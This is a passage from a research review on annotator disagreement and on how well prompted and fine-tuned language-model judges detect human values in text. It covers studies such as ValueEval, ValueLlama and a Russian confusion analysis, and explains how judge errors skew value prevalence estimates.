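Epstein and colleagues conclude that posts do not always have one correct label. They place their study within perspectivism, the view that disagreement between annotators is often information about how different people read a text rather than noise to remove. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

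1. The raters understood the values, because they had passed through training and a gating task.
2. They still disagreed a great deal.
3. The disagreement was partly predictable from the individual rater, so it was not just random error.
4. The competing readings were reasonable.
5. If informed readers reasonably and consistently differ over whether a post expresses a value, nothing else makes one of them right.
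6. Such a post therefore has no single correct label for that value.

The training is weak evidence that raters understood all nineteen values. The qualifying task covered only two of them, and raters needed only two correct answers out of four to pass. If the questions were yes-or-no, someone guessing at random would have passed 69% of the time. Some of the remaining disagreement must come from raters who never properly learned the definitions.

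It is also hard to tell how much raters disagree from a correlation of 0.201, as Epstein and colleagues say. Suppose one person gives a post 1 for caring and zero for everything else, and another gives it 1 for tolerance and zero for everything else. They agree on 17 of the 19 values, but their rank correlation is slightly below zero. If both give zero for every value, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined and the researchers have to leave the post out. The rating procedure may add to the problem, because a rater who skips a broad group of values gives zero to every value in it. Epstein and colleagues therefore treat their correlations as a conservative measure, useful for comparing people and models but not for judging agreement in absolute terms. Still, average differences of about 1.6 points on a seven-point scale for caring and humility suggest that the measure is not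 the only source of the disagreement.

The most important part of the argument is that ratings can be predicted using information about the individual, since random mistakes would not be predictable. But the gain from personalisation is modest, and part of it may come from extra training data, because the personalised model learned from ratings of 3,000 posts and the fine-tuned model from only 600. The comparison doesn't include a version with the extra data but without the 25 personal answers, so it is unclear how much those answers contributed.

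Even when an annotator consistently differs from others, the reason may not be a difference in perspective. According to *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026), earlier research found that models of individual annotators often improve by learning personal labelling habits rather than patterns shared by a demographic group. For example, an annotator might rate caring highly whenever a post is friendly. A model could predict those ratings, but the habit could easily come from misunderstanding the definition of caring, which concerns devotion to people close to oneself.

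The raters' explanations are better evidence that competing readings can be reasonable. One post described a new professional American football player thanking a primary school teacher. A rater who emphasised caring and dependability wrote that "it's important to thank those who inspire us", while another saw a story about the player's success. Both readings are right, and they are compatible because a post can express caring and achievement at once. A reference label listing both values would satisfy both raters. In cases like this, each rater noticed only part of what was there, so a list drawn from several readers may be more correct than any one reader's.

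A harder case is a post pointing out that not every disability is visible. All its raters agreed that it strongly expresses concern for everyone's welfare and does not express tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some took the post as a reminder to be humble about what one can tell from a person's appearance, and others saw hardly any humility in it. It is difficult to say what further fact about the post could settle this disagreement.

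Even when annotators disagree reasonably, a text may still have a correct label, because what readers perceive can differ from what the text expresses. Suppose half of a post's readers miss its sarcasm and conclude that it praises obedience. A personalised judge, which predicts what each reader perceives, should predict that reading for them, but the post still mocks obedience. The link between raters' own values and the values they see in a text strengthens this objection. If ambitious people see achievement everywhere, a researcher could reasonably treat this as a bias to correct or as a perspective to preserve.

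A perspectivist could answer that sarcasm is an easy case because the writer's intention settles the meaning. In other cases, such as whether a post about disabilities expresses humility, the answer may depend only on how competent readers interpret the post. This is plausible for borderline cases, but it doesn't show that every reader is competent.

Which question matters also depends on what the labels are for. Epstein and colleagues want to help social media platforms show people posts that fit their values, so each user's perception is the right target. A value profile of a language model is usually meant to describe the model's answers. If the labels depend on who reads the answers, the profile also describes the readers, and a researcher has to say who they were. The evidence supports the conclusion that some combinations of text and value have no single correct label. It doesn't support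 giving up on correct labels in general, because there was agreement about the other two values in the disability post.

### Labels change with experience

Annotators may also disagree because some have worked with a concept longer than others. *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) studies "moralizations" in German texts. A moralization invokes a moral value to support a demand. One of the paper's examples is "We should all stop eating meat because it causes unnecessary suffering to animals". A neutral report on research into child poverty is not a moralization, although it mentions a moral problem. The task is therefore to detect a particular use of moral values rather than to name a value.

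Five people labelled the same 150 passages using the same detailed instructions. The two student assistants, who had been on the project for a few months, found moralizations in 23% and 24% of the passages. The three experts, who had spent between one and more than two years on it, found them in 38% on average and agreed with each other more than the students did. Becker and colleagues explain that the everyday idea of moralizing is narrower than their definition, so people find more cases as they become familiar with the definition.

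This fits the numbers, but five people are too few to separate the effect of experience from personal differences. The experts had also worked together on the project, so their higher agreement could come from shared conventions as well as better understanding. A stronger test would be to have the students relabel the passages after another year. If they moved towards the experts, their earlier labels would seem to reflect incomplete learning more than a different perspective.

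How accurate a judge appears depends strongly on which annotators it is compared with. Language models found moralizations in 59% of the same passages. They seem to flag about 35 percentage points too many when compared with the students, and 21 points too many when compared with the experts. In the corpus itself, which was annotated through a longer process with several rounds of review, 73 of the 150 passages (49%) are labeled as moralizations, only 10 points fewer than the models found.

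Becker and colleagues also examined passages that a model had flagged but most of the five people had not. Some were clear model errors, where a word such as "duty" appeared in a neutral description or a quotation. Others lacked context because each passage was only about five sentences long. People could reasonably label a third group either way. Counting all of these as equal errors would understate how well the models did, particularly the better ones, whose false alarms included more borderline cases.

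### Predicting which texts will divide annotators

If disagreement follows a pattern, a model might predict it before anyone labels a text. Researchers could then collect extra labels only for the texts that need them. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues tried to predict disagreement about the ValueEval arguments in *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025). One argument was that a multi-party political system would bring fresh ideas to the fore. One annotator linked it to universalism, and another to achievement and personal security.

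The researchers used the eight most common value categories and the four annotators whose work overlapped most. An argument counted as divisive for a value if at least one of the four labelled it differently from the others. The researchers compared two ways of finding divisive arguments. In the indirect approach, models predicted each annotator's value labels, and the researchers checked whether the predictions differed. In the direct approach, a model learned from examples which arguments divide annotators, without predicting each annotator's labels.

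The best version of the direct approach, a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, reached an average F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.51 for random guessing. The indirect approach reached at most 0.36, probably because small errors in predicting each person's labels add up. A single wrong prediction can create a false disagreement or hide a real one.

The 0.80 figure may overstate performance in ordinary use. A random guesser's precision equals the share of divisive arguments in the test data, which was between 0.51 and 0.55 for every value. Homayounirad and colleagues balanced the data for the direct approach by paraphrasing arguments from the smaller class, and the nearly equal shares suggest that the test data were balanced too. If only 20% of arguments were divisive, a model with the same error rates would have an F1 of roughly 0.63. The indirect approach did not use balanced data,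 so the gap between the two approaches may also be smaller than it appears.

Successfully predicting that annotators will disagree does not explain why they disagree. Under this definition, one careless annotator is enough to make an argument divisive, and disagreement caused by confusing wording can be as predictable as disagreement caused by a real difference in outlook. Homayounirad and colleagues acknowledge that their labels mix subjectivity with noise. They mention two remedies from earlier research: letting annotators discuss their labels and checking whether their explanations hold up.

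The values that annotators disagree about also vary between studies. In the argument data, annotators disagreed relatively often about achievement and rarely about dependability. Homayounirad and colleagues suggest that values tied to personal interests are more subjective than those about society as a whole. But Epstein and colleagues found more disagreement about dependability than about achievement. The two studies measured disagreement differently, and how common a value is affects both measures, so it isn't safe to assume that a value that is easy to label in arguments will also be easy to label in a model's answers.

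### Keeping more than one label

Researchers who accept that some texts have several valid labels can keep every annotator's label instead of only the majority's. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) describes this as a central aim of perspectivism, along with testing models against individual labels. The way labels are combined can change a value profile considerably, and only the individual labels reveal this. Suppose five readers label 100 answers from a model. In 40 of the answers, two of the five readers see benevolence, and in the other 60 nobody does. Benevolence is then present in none of the answers by majority vote, in 40% if one reader is enough, and in 16% for the average reader.

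Keeping annotators' differing labels is sometimes called weak perspectivism. Strong perspectivism also builds the differences into the model's output, as Epstein and colleagues did for individuals. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, do this for groups. They sort labels by the values behind them, for example by clustering the reasons annotators gave, and train a model to predict how each group would label a text. They also train it to give accurate probabilities within each group, so that a prediction of 70% should come true about 70% of the time for a minority group as well as overall.

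This makes it harder for a large group to outweigh a small one, but it requires information that a researcher may not have. When the groups are made by clustering annotators' reasons, the model needs an annotator's reason for a label before it can choose the group and predict that label, and the reason may already reveal the label. A new set of model answers that nobody has read has no such reasons, so a researcher would have to decide in advance which groups of readers the profile should represent.

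## How well prompted and fine-tuned judges match human labels

Most tests of value judges compare each label with a single reference label, even when annotators disagree about the text. Both prompted and fine-tuned judges get modest scores on these tests, especially for rare values. Recent studies also compare judges with individual annotators, and the best models do about as well as people in those comparisons. The evidence supports some researchers' conclusion that a good model can replace human annotators, but only under certain conditions.

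### How researchers build each kind of judge

The instructions for a prompted judge can be very short. The prompt in *Beyond Human Judgment* names the five moral foundations without defining them and contains an instruction to mark each as true or false. A researcher can switch to another value system by rewriting the prompt, but still needs human labels to check the results.

Long lists of definitions can cause errors. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) report in *EAVIT* that Schwartz's definitions run to about 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), and that OpenAI models from 2024 tended to pick values defined near the beginning or end of the list. Asking about one value at a time avoids this, but 20 values then take 20 queries per text. A prompted judge may also refuse to label a text. In a side experiment for *Beyond Human Judgment*, a commercial filter rejected about 10% of the tweets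 as abusive or sexual. Angry texts probably trigger such filters more often than calm ones, so the missing labels could bias a value profile.

A fine-tuned judge needs thousands of labelled texts. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, trained DeBERTa on 44,758 sentences. For each sentence, the model returns a probability for each of the 19 values in Schwartz's longer list, and a value counts as present if its probability reaches a threshold. Yeste and Rosso chose the threshold for each value that gave the highest F1 on a separate set of sentences. A lower threshold would find more of the true cases but also make the value look more common in a profile.

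A fine-tuned judge can learn only what the labels contain. Humility appears in 0.24% of the sentences in this dataset, so the model had roughly 100 examples of it. The judge also learns the annotators' habits, including their mistakes. It usually needs new labels if the researcher changes the value system.

### ValueLlama

Ye and colleagues designed ValueLlama to work with any value system. It is a version of the open model Llama 3 8B that receives the name of a value together with a short statement. A researcher can therefore ask about values that never came up in training. Labelling a longer text takes four steps:

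1. A general language model (originally GPT-3.5 Turbo) splits the text into short statements. Each should make sense on its own and reflect something the writer cares about.
2. ValueLlama estimates the probability that a statement is relevant to the value. If this is 0.5 or less, the statement gets no score.
3. For a relevant statement, ValueLlama estimates the probabilities that it supports the value, opposes it or does neither. If "neither" is the likeliest, the statement again gets no score. Otherwise, its score is p(supports) − p(opposes).
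4. The researcher averages the scores.

Suppose the reply to the law student contains two statements relevant to conformity. The first is that the parents' disapproval is no reason to stay, and ValueLlama assigns it a 0.05 probability of supporting conformity and a 0.85 probability of opposing it. The second is that the student should avoid hurting the parents, and its probabilities are 0.60 and 0.20. The scores are −0.80 and 0.40, so the average is −0.20. The separate scores show that the advice both supports and opposes conformity, but the average does not show this.

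Ye and colleagues tested ValueLlama on 200 questionnaire items about 50 values that they had kept out of its training. It classified relevance correctly in 90.0% of cases and stance in 91.5%. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 79.8% and 87.5%. These results are only weak evidence about ordinary texts, because questionnaire items express their values plainly. Also, 146 of the 200 items support their value, so a judge that always answered "supports" would score 73% on stance.

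Ye and colleagues also scored 791 blogs with ValueLlama and compared the scores with those from an older method that counts words related to each value. For four broad groups of values, the two methods correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09. Correlations this small suggest that at least one of the methods measures values poorly, though Ye and colleagues count it in ValueLlama's favour that all four are positive.

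### The ValueEval competitions

Two public competitions, both called ValueEval, produced the standard tests for fine-tuned judges. In 2023, teams had to find 20 categories of values in the arguments that Mirzakhmedova and colleagues describe. *Task 4. ValueEval* (Kiesel, 2023) reports that 39 teams took part and that agreement among the crowd workers who labelled the arguments had an alpha of 0.49. The winning method, described in *Adam-Smith at SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Schroter, Dementieva and Groh, 2023), combined the outputs of several fine-tuned language models and applied one threshold to all the values. It achieved an F1 of 0.56. Schroter and colleagues found that a much smaller combination would have done almost as well.

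*Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) explains that the 2024 competition moved from short arguments to single sentences from news articles and political manifestos. Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024), the organisers' page, reports that the winning team fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, and reached an average F1 of 0.39 across Schwartz's nineteen values. A simple fine-tuned model that the organisers supplied for comparison reached 0.24, and random guessing reached 0.06.

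Scores varied widely between values. The winning system scored 0.63 on concern for nature and 0.51 on obeying rules, but only 0.15 on self-directed thought and 0.00 on humility. No entry scored above 0.19 on self-directed thought or 0.15 on humility.

Rarity explains part of the difficulty. At a prevalence of 0.24%, about 35 of 14,569 test sentences would express humility. Suppose a judge finds 20 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other sentences, or about 145. Most of its flags are then wrong, and its F1 is only 0.20. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because self-directed thought also has a low score and the definitions of both values leave a lot open to interpretation.

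A second task in 2024 asked systems to classify stance, meaning whether the events described in a sentence fulfil or frustrate a value that people had found in it. The best F1 was 0.83, and the organisers' simple model reached 0.81. Finding the value therefore seems harder than classifying the stance, although scores on the two tasks are not directly comparable because the stance task offered only two answers and left out every sentence without a value.

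### Scores since the competitions

Zhu and colleagues tested newer judges on the 2023 arguments. The table includes the competition's winner for comparison.

| Judge | F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, prompted | 0.27 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.42 |
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned on labels | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o, one query for all values | 0.52 |
| Winner in 2023 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned with explanations and extra examples | 0.57 |
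| GPT-4o, one query per value, with reasoning | 0.58 |

Neither prompted nor fine-tuned judges clearly match human labels better. Llama 2's score depended heavily on how researchers trained it, rising from 0.45 to 0.57 when GPT-4o mini added a short explanation to each human label and wrote about 8,000 more examples, many of them for rare values. Feeding the fine-tuned model's guesses to GPT-4o raised F1 to 0.69. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so researchers could reach at least these scores today.

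On the 2024 sentences, fine-tuned judges have done better than prompted ones. In *Beyond Independent Labels*, a fine-tuned DeBERTa reached an F1 of 0.293, while the much larger Qwen2.5 72B, prompted with definitions, reached 0.243. Annotators assigned an average of 0.58 values per sentence, and DeBERTa assigned 0.80. Qwen assigned 1.07, almost twice as many as the annotators, probably in part because it hadn't been shown how sparingly they used labels.

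In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) gave the judges either the sentence alone or the whole document around it. The document raised DeBERTa's F1 from 0.260 to 0.285 but lowered Qwen's from 0.215 to 0.171. They then added two passages from a guide of 58 short definitions and rules, such as how to tell personal security from the security of society. This raised DeBERTa's F1 to 0.314, the highest in the study. The best prompted judge reached 0.241.

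DeBERTa did almost as well (0.311) when the relevant passages were replaced with random ones from the same guide. When the prompted model Gemma 3 12B had the whole document, it gained two points of F1 from relevant passages but almost nothing from random ones. This is probably because a fine-tuned judge learns the whole value system from the many passages it sees in training, while a prompted judge benefits only from guidance on the text it is classifying.

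These results don't show that a small fine-tuned judge beats the best current models. The prompted models date from 2024 and early 2025 and were given no labelled examples, whereas DeBERTa was trained on sentences labelled by the same annotators and drawn from the same kinds of source as the test. Epstein and colleagues saw a similar effect in GPT-4o, which agreed with people much better after fine-tuning on their ratings. Three recent studies compare judges with people on the same texts, each in a different way.

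### Moral foundations: estimating annotators' errors

*Beyond Human Judgment* compares three models from 2024 and 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick) with nearly 700 annotators. These people had labelled tweets, Reddit comments and news extracts for the five moral foundations. Instead of taking a majority vote, the researchers used a Bayesian model. It assumes that each text has a true but unknown label, and that each annotator has a personal rate of missing a foundation and a personal rate of false alarms. The model estimates the true labels and the error rates together. For a given text, the probability that a foundation is present is proportional to:

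prevalence × P(annotator 1's label | present) × P(annotator 2's label | present) × …

The probability that it is absent has the same form, and the two must add up to 1.

Suppose a foundation is present in 10% of texts and each of three annotators finds half of the true cases. Two mark a text "absent" and one marks it "present". If each annotator wrongly marks 5% of the remaining texts "present", the probability that the foundation is present is 24%. If the annotator who marked this text "present" makes that mistake on only 1%, the probability is 61%. A majority vote would label the text "absent" in both cases, even though the one careful annotator is probably right in the second.

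The researchers added each language model to this calculation as one more annotator. On average, the models missed 19.4% of the cases in which a foundation was present, while people missed 52.7%. The models raised false alarms on 16.1% of the other texts, compared with 10.1% for people. The models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of true cases found and the share of other texts correctly marked "absent".

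A model can detect more true cases than a person and still estimate a value's prevalence less accurately. If a foundation is present in 100 of 1,000 texts, a model with these average error rates would flag about 226 texts, 81 of them correctly, while a person would flag about 138, 47 of them correctly. The estimated prevalence would be 23% from the model and 14% from the person, when the true figure is 10%. Some individual error rates are worse than the average. Claude wrongly flagged care in 35.8% of tweets without it, compared with 6.9% for people.

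The finding that people miss half of all moral content depends on the statistical model. The simplest such models assume that annotators make errors independently. If several annotators and a language model all tend to read morality into political complaints, the statistical model may treat those readings as correct and count the more cautious annotators' labels as misses. The researchers therefore asked an independent expert to review posts in which the language models had found much more moral content than people had, and the expert agreed with the language models in most cases.

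The published examples are less convincing. One post criticises a therapist for breaking a patient's confidence. No annotator found moral language in it, which looks like a human error. But Claude marked all five foundations, including sanctity, arguing that the post treats confidentiality in therapy as sacred. Some of the models' extra labels probably come from a low threshold for applying a label rather than from closer reading.

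### Twelve interviews

Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, tested judges on much longer texts, the translated transcripts of twelve two-hour interviews with people in China about their hopes, worries and families. Six experts in ethnographic analysis picked the most prominent values in each interview. Their majority vote gave three of Schwartz's ten values per interview, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.389. Four open models did the same task with four prompts, reading each transcript either whole or in segments.

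| | Which three values (F1) | Order of the values |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.2 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 56.6 | 37.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.1 | 34.7 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 50.3 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 8B | 24.9 | 17.9 |

All scores are out of 100. The experts' row shows how well one expert matched the combined judgement of the others. The score for order is rank-biased overlap, which gives most weight to agreement at the top of the list. Qwen scored close to the experts on identifying which values appear but well below them on ranking those values, so it is a poor guide to what matters most to a person. Even the experts' F1 was only 58, and guessing three values at random would give about 30.

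Kostina and colleagues also compared how much a model's answers on each value varied between prompts with how much the experts' answers varied. If both vary on the same values, the model's variation may reflect real ambiguity in the interviews. The correlation was moderate for Qwen (0.46) and lower for the others. Llama's answers varied much less than the experts' did, so rerunning it with new prompts would give a researcher a false impression of certainty. However, there is no strong reason to expect the two kinds of variation to match, because rewording a prompt is different from asking another person.

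The differences between the three better models may be due to chance, since there were only twelve interviews. Combining three models by vote raised F1 by 8 to 10 points over the average single model, so the models did not all make the same mistakes.

### Thirteen models and fourteen tasks

In the broadest and most recent comparison, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published political science studies, such as whether a text is about taxes or uses moral rhetoric. The three researchers, all doctoral students, labelled 100 texts per question without discussing them. Thirteen models, ranging from Mistral 7B (released in 2024) to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 (released in 2026), followed the same written instructions.

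Agreement between people ranged from an alpha of 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, with moral rhetoric at 0.46. On the seven questions where people agreed more, their agreement with one another averaged 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B had an agreement with people of between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, agreement between people averaged 0.28, and agreement between these models and people ranged from 0.29 to 0.44.

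The researchers then looked at where the disagreements fell. They held out one person at a time and called a text clear if the other two agreed on it. For the questions with higher human agreement, the models matched the held-out person on 89% of the clear texts but only 66% of the rest. Some of this drop would occur with any judge, because the third person's label is hard to predict when the other two are split. Better evidence comes from disagreement among the models themselves, which the researchers measured as

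2p(1 − p)

where p is the share of models that answer "yes". It averaged 0.075 on texts where all three people agreed and 0.250 where they were split. With 13 models, 0.25 is about what two dissenting models would produce. The models had no access to the human labels, so the common pattern suggests that the texts or the instructions were unclear.

The researchers rewrote the instructions for one question, adding clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models' agreement with people reached 0.54 to 0.64. Agreement with people fell for the two weakest models, apparently because they couldn't follow the longer instructions.

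The study also included 165 crowd workers, who agreed with the three researchers less than the recent models did. The evidence is indirect for value judges, because only the question about moral rhetoric comes close to values and none uses a value system.

### Can a judge replace human annotators?

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that quality alone gives little reason to prefer careful human labels to a model's. They reason that researchers have no direct access to the correct label, so they treat agreement among competent people as the best available sign of quality. If a model agrees with those people as well as they agree with each other, its labels should be as good as those of an additional competent person, and a researcher can use the model instead of hiring that person.

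How much this proves depends on how well people agree with each other. On emotive rhetoric, human alpha was about zero, so a coin toss would have done as well as people, as in Omar and colleagues' simulations. Nakamura and colleagues did not include a training or practice round, and they acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. The revised instructions partly address this, because some models kept up with people even after human agreement had more than doubled. But that was on a single yes-or-no question about one topic, and labelling nineteen values is harder.

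Another objection is that **models may share errors**. Suppose three people each label 80% of texts correctly and make their mistakes independently. Their majority vote is right on about 90% of texts. If three models are also each right on 80% of texts but always give the same answer, their majority vote is right on only 80%. The models would still look more reliable than the people, because they never disagree.

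There is some evidence that models share errors. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, had people and models make moral judgements about 500 short scenarios. Three leading models agreed on 91% of them, and people agreed on 88%. This isn't proof, since better judges would also agree more.

Human annotators share biases too. Hoover and colleagues' student annotators were mostly liberal, and adding more students like them would not have corrected for that. The gain that Kostina and colleagues got from combining models shows that different models' errors overlap only partly, but checking one model against another can't reveal an error they all make. Finding those errors takes human labels on a random sample, including texts on which every model agrees.

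**The majority of annotators may also be wrong.** If people miss half of the moral content in a set of texts, a judge that matches them perfectly will miss it too, and a better judge will score lower for finding it. Some of the judge's apparent errors would then be the annotators' errors, which supports replacing annotators with judges. But the same possibility weakens the case for replacement, because that case relies on agreement with people as evidence of quality. A more convincing test would have experts settle the disputed texts without knowing which labels came from a model.

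**Models can also choose the same label as people for different reasons.** Machidon and colleagues collected reasons as well as judgements from annotators and models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of the scenarios, but their reasons often differed. In one scenario, a driver refuses to pay a toll because the car is stolen. Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong. Across all the scenarios about duties and excuses, people's most common reason was "irrelevant" (38%), while the leading models' was "morally wrong" (57%).

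High agreement on moral verdicts is poor evidence that a model will find the same values in a text as people do. A person and a model may agree that an act is wrong while one sees a broken promise and the other a lack of respect. This difference matters more for value labels than for verdicts, because a judge that classifies values would have to choose between such descriptions.

People also differ in their reasons, so the gap between people and models is smaller than the toll example suggests. When annotators chose moral principles for the scenarios about duties, the average overlap was 0.27 between two people and 0.24 between a person and a model, on a scale from 0 to 1. For everyday moral situations, the figures were 0.42 and 0.35. Machidon and colleagues point out that a model's stated reasons may differ from what produced its label.

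A researcher who only wants to count labels correctly can reasonably ignore why a judge chose each label, as long as the new texts resemble the ones used to check the judge against human labels. But a judge that labels a text "security" because it contains the word "safe" may agree with people on news articles and disagree with them on a model's answers, where "safe" often appears in routine warnings.

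A high agreement score can justify using a capable model in place of one more annotator, for the values and kind of text on which researchers have tested it. People are still needed, and Nakamura and colleagues recommend that researchers write the instructions, label a small random sample by hand and review the texts on which models disagree.

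## Which values judges confuse, and how this distorts a value profile

An agreement score reflects how often a judge is wrong, but not which values it confuses. Suppose a judge names the strongest value in 1,000 texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values, and gets 30% of them wrong at random. Each value loses about 30 texts and gains about 30 from the other nine, so the profile is still about right. A second judge's only mistake is to classify 30 of the universalism texts as benevolence. It is right on 97% of the texts, but its profile shows 70 texts for universalism and 130 for benevolence.

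The second judge makes a directed error. It regularly reads one value as another, so its profile undercounts one value and overcounts the other. Labelling more texts doesn't help, because the same shift appears in every batch. Random errors cancel fully only when all values are equally common. Otherwise, they make the profile flatter than it should be. If one value is strongest in 550 texts and the other nine in 50 each, the first judge reports 400 for the common value and about 67 for each of the rare ones.

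### A test in Russian

Chetvergov and colleagues looked for directed errors in their 1,000 short Russian texts. They selected these from a pool of 70,649, mostly messages on sensitive topics or messages marked as inappropriate in an earlier dataset. The fine-tuned judge ValueLlama labelled the pool, and GPT-4.1 mini labelled 43,165 of those texts. The two models agreed on the strongest value in 14,516. Chetvergov and colleagues then took the 100 highest-scoring of these for each value, limiting how many came from any one source.

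Twenty-one models were given the same prompt, and one was dropped from the analysis because over 40% of its answers were unusable. The other 20 put the reference value first in 68.3% of cases and among their top three in 89.2%. The best model, Gemma 4 26B, put it first in 85.9%.

In 50.9% of the errors, the model chose a value next to the reference value on Schwartz's circle. The reference value was the model's second or third choice in 87.5% of these cases, compared with 47.2% of other errors.

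To judge whether 50.9% is high, the researchers estimated how often models would confuse neighbours by chance. Two of the nine possible wrong answers are neighbours, so choosing among them at random would give 22%, but a model that overuses certain labels could depart from this without confusing any particular pair. The researchers therefore shuffled each model's wrong answers 10,000 times among the texts it had got wrong, without changing the number of errors on each value or the number of times the model wrongly gave each label. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 30 of them on universalism texts, and 20 of its wrong answers are "benevolence". Shuffling would assign "benevolence" to a universalism text about six times. If the model made that error 18 times, its overall rate of wrongly answering "benevolence" can't explain the difference. With shuffled answers, neighbours would account for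 24.4% of errors, less than half the observed share.

Eight of the 90 possible directed confusions exceeded the baseline consistently across models. The table shows four of the confusions for which both directions are known.

| Reference value | Read as | How often | Reverse error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
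| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

The models also tended to mislabel security as power, and achievement as self-direction. The researchers examined the 62 texts on which at least half of the models shared one of six common confusions. In 23 of these texts, the models classified concern for everyone as care for particular people, so they might treat a demand for equal access as charity. In 11, they labelled obedience to a rule as security because the rule kept people safe. In nine, they mistook protective control for a wish to dominate.

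The models differed widely in their errors. Qwen2.5 Coder 14B, from 2024, labeled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, while Gemma 4 rarely made most of these mistakes. The table shows stimulation and hedonism being confused about equally in both directions, partly because it averages models with opposite biases. SOLAR 10.7B, from 2023, labeled 71% of the hedonism texts as stimulation, and Granite 3.3 8B labeled 66% of the stimulation texts as hedonism. Models from the same family were hardly more alike in their errors than unrelated models, so a researcher who switches to a new version of a judge needs to check its confusions again.

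### How far to trust these error rates

Two people independently labelled every text. At least one of them agreed with the reference label in 95.0% of cases, and both did in 61.1%. The 95.0% figure comes from a lenient test, since if two people guessed at random between universalism and benevolence, at least one would match the reference label 75% of the time. But the annotators agreed on a different value for only about 13 texts, so the reference labels contain few clear mistakes.

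Unclear texts don't explain most of the models' errors either. On the 611 texts where both annotators confirmed the label, accuracy rose only to 70.6%, and all eight confusions remained.

The selection of texts is a bigger problem. The researchers kept only texts on which ValueLlama and GPT-4.1 mini agreed, which excluded two thirds of the texts that both had labelled. The models agreed on 58% of the texts that ValueLlama labelled as power, but on only 23% of those it labelled as universalism. If ValueLlama chose universalism and GPT-4.1 mini chose benevolence, the text was dropped, so the test leaves out many of the texts on which judges are most likely to confuse the two. Error rates on ordinary texts are probably higher.

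Selection may also favour judges that resemble the two models. Individual annotators matched the reference label 78.1% of the time, less often than Gemma 4 did. Gemma may classify values more accurately than the annotators, or it may agree more with other models.

The prompt, by contrast, probably raised error rates, because it gave only the names of the values. Schwartz distinguishes universalism from benevolence by whose welfare is at stake, which the everyday meanings of the words don't make clear. A judge given definitions might confuse them less. Milkova and Rudnev (2026) report in *Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts* that repeatedly revising a prompt after studying a model's errors reduced wrong attributions and brought the model's labels closer to those of experts.

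### How errors become shares

When a judge decides separately whether each value is present, two figures determine the share it reports. Sensitivity is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of texts without the value that the judge correctly marks "absent". As Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, the judge will on average report

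observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

where p is the value's true prevalence. Suppose a value is present in 20% of 1,000 answers, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. It finds 160 of the 200 answers that contain the value and wrongly flags 80 of the other 800. It therefore reports 240 answers, or 24%.

The same judge can overstate one value and understate another:

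| True prevalence | Rate the judge reports |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10.7% |
| 5% | 13.5% |
| 20% | 24% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 60% | 52% |

Misses and false alarms cancel only when

p = (1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)]

which is one third here. The judge overstates any value rarer than that and understates any value that is more common. With the average error rates in *Beyond Human Judgment*, the point of balance is about 45% for the language models and 16% for people. The models would therefore overstate a moral foundation that is present in 30% of texts, and the human annotators would understate it.

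For rare values, false alarms matter far more than misses, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) notes for content moderation. If 1% of texts express a value, a judge with perfect sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9 would still flag 10.9% of texts. Raising specificity to 0.99, instead of making sensitivity perfect, would lower that figure to 1.8%.

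Error rates also differ between values, which can reverse the values' order in a profile. Suppose universalism is present in 15% of a model's answers and security in 10%. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.99 for universalism, and a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95 for security. It reports universalism in 9.9% of answers and security in 13.5%, so the model appears to express security more often.

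A judge's total can be accurate even when many of its labels are wrong, because opposite errors cancel out. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge checked whether recommended items really existed in a catalogue. It got 24 labels wrong, but these were 8 false alarms and 16 misses, which partly cancelled out and moved the overall rate by only 4 percentage points. This cancellation doesn't help researchers who want to quote individual answers as examples of a value.

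### Single values and broad groups

If the judge picks one value per text, the calculation has to include every confusion. The reported share of benevolence, for example, is the share of benevolence texts that the judge labels correctly, plus the texts it wrongly moves there from each of the other nine values:

reported share of a = Σ over b of [true share of b × P(judge says a | true value is b)]

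Suppose a judge confuses only universalism and benevolence, at the average rates from the Russian study. If a model's answers are 30% universalism and 10% benevolence, the judge reports 21.4% and 18.6%, so a threefold difference almost disappears. If the percentages are reversed, it reports 7.9% universalism and 32.1% benevolence, which is much closer to the truth. The same judge can therefore distort one model's profile much more than another's, which makes comparing them unfair.

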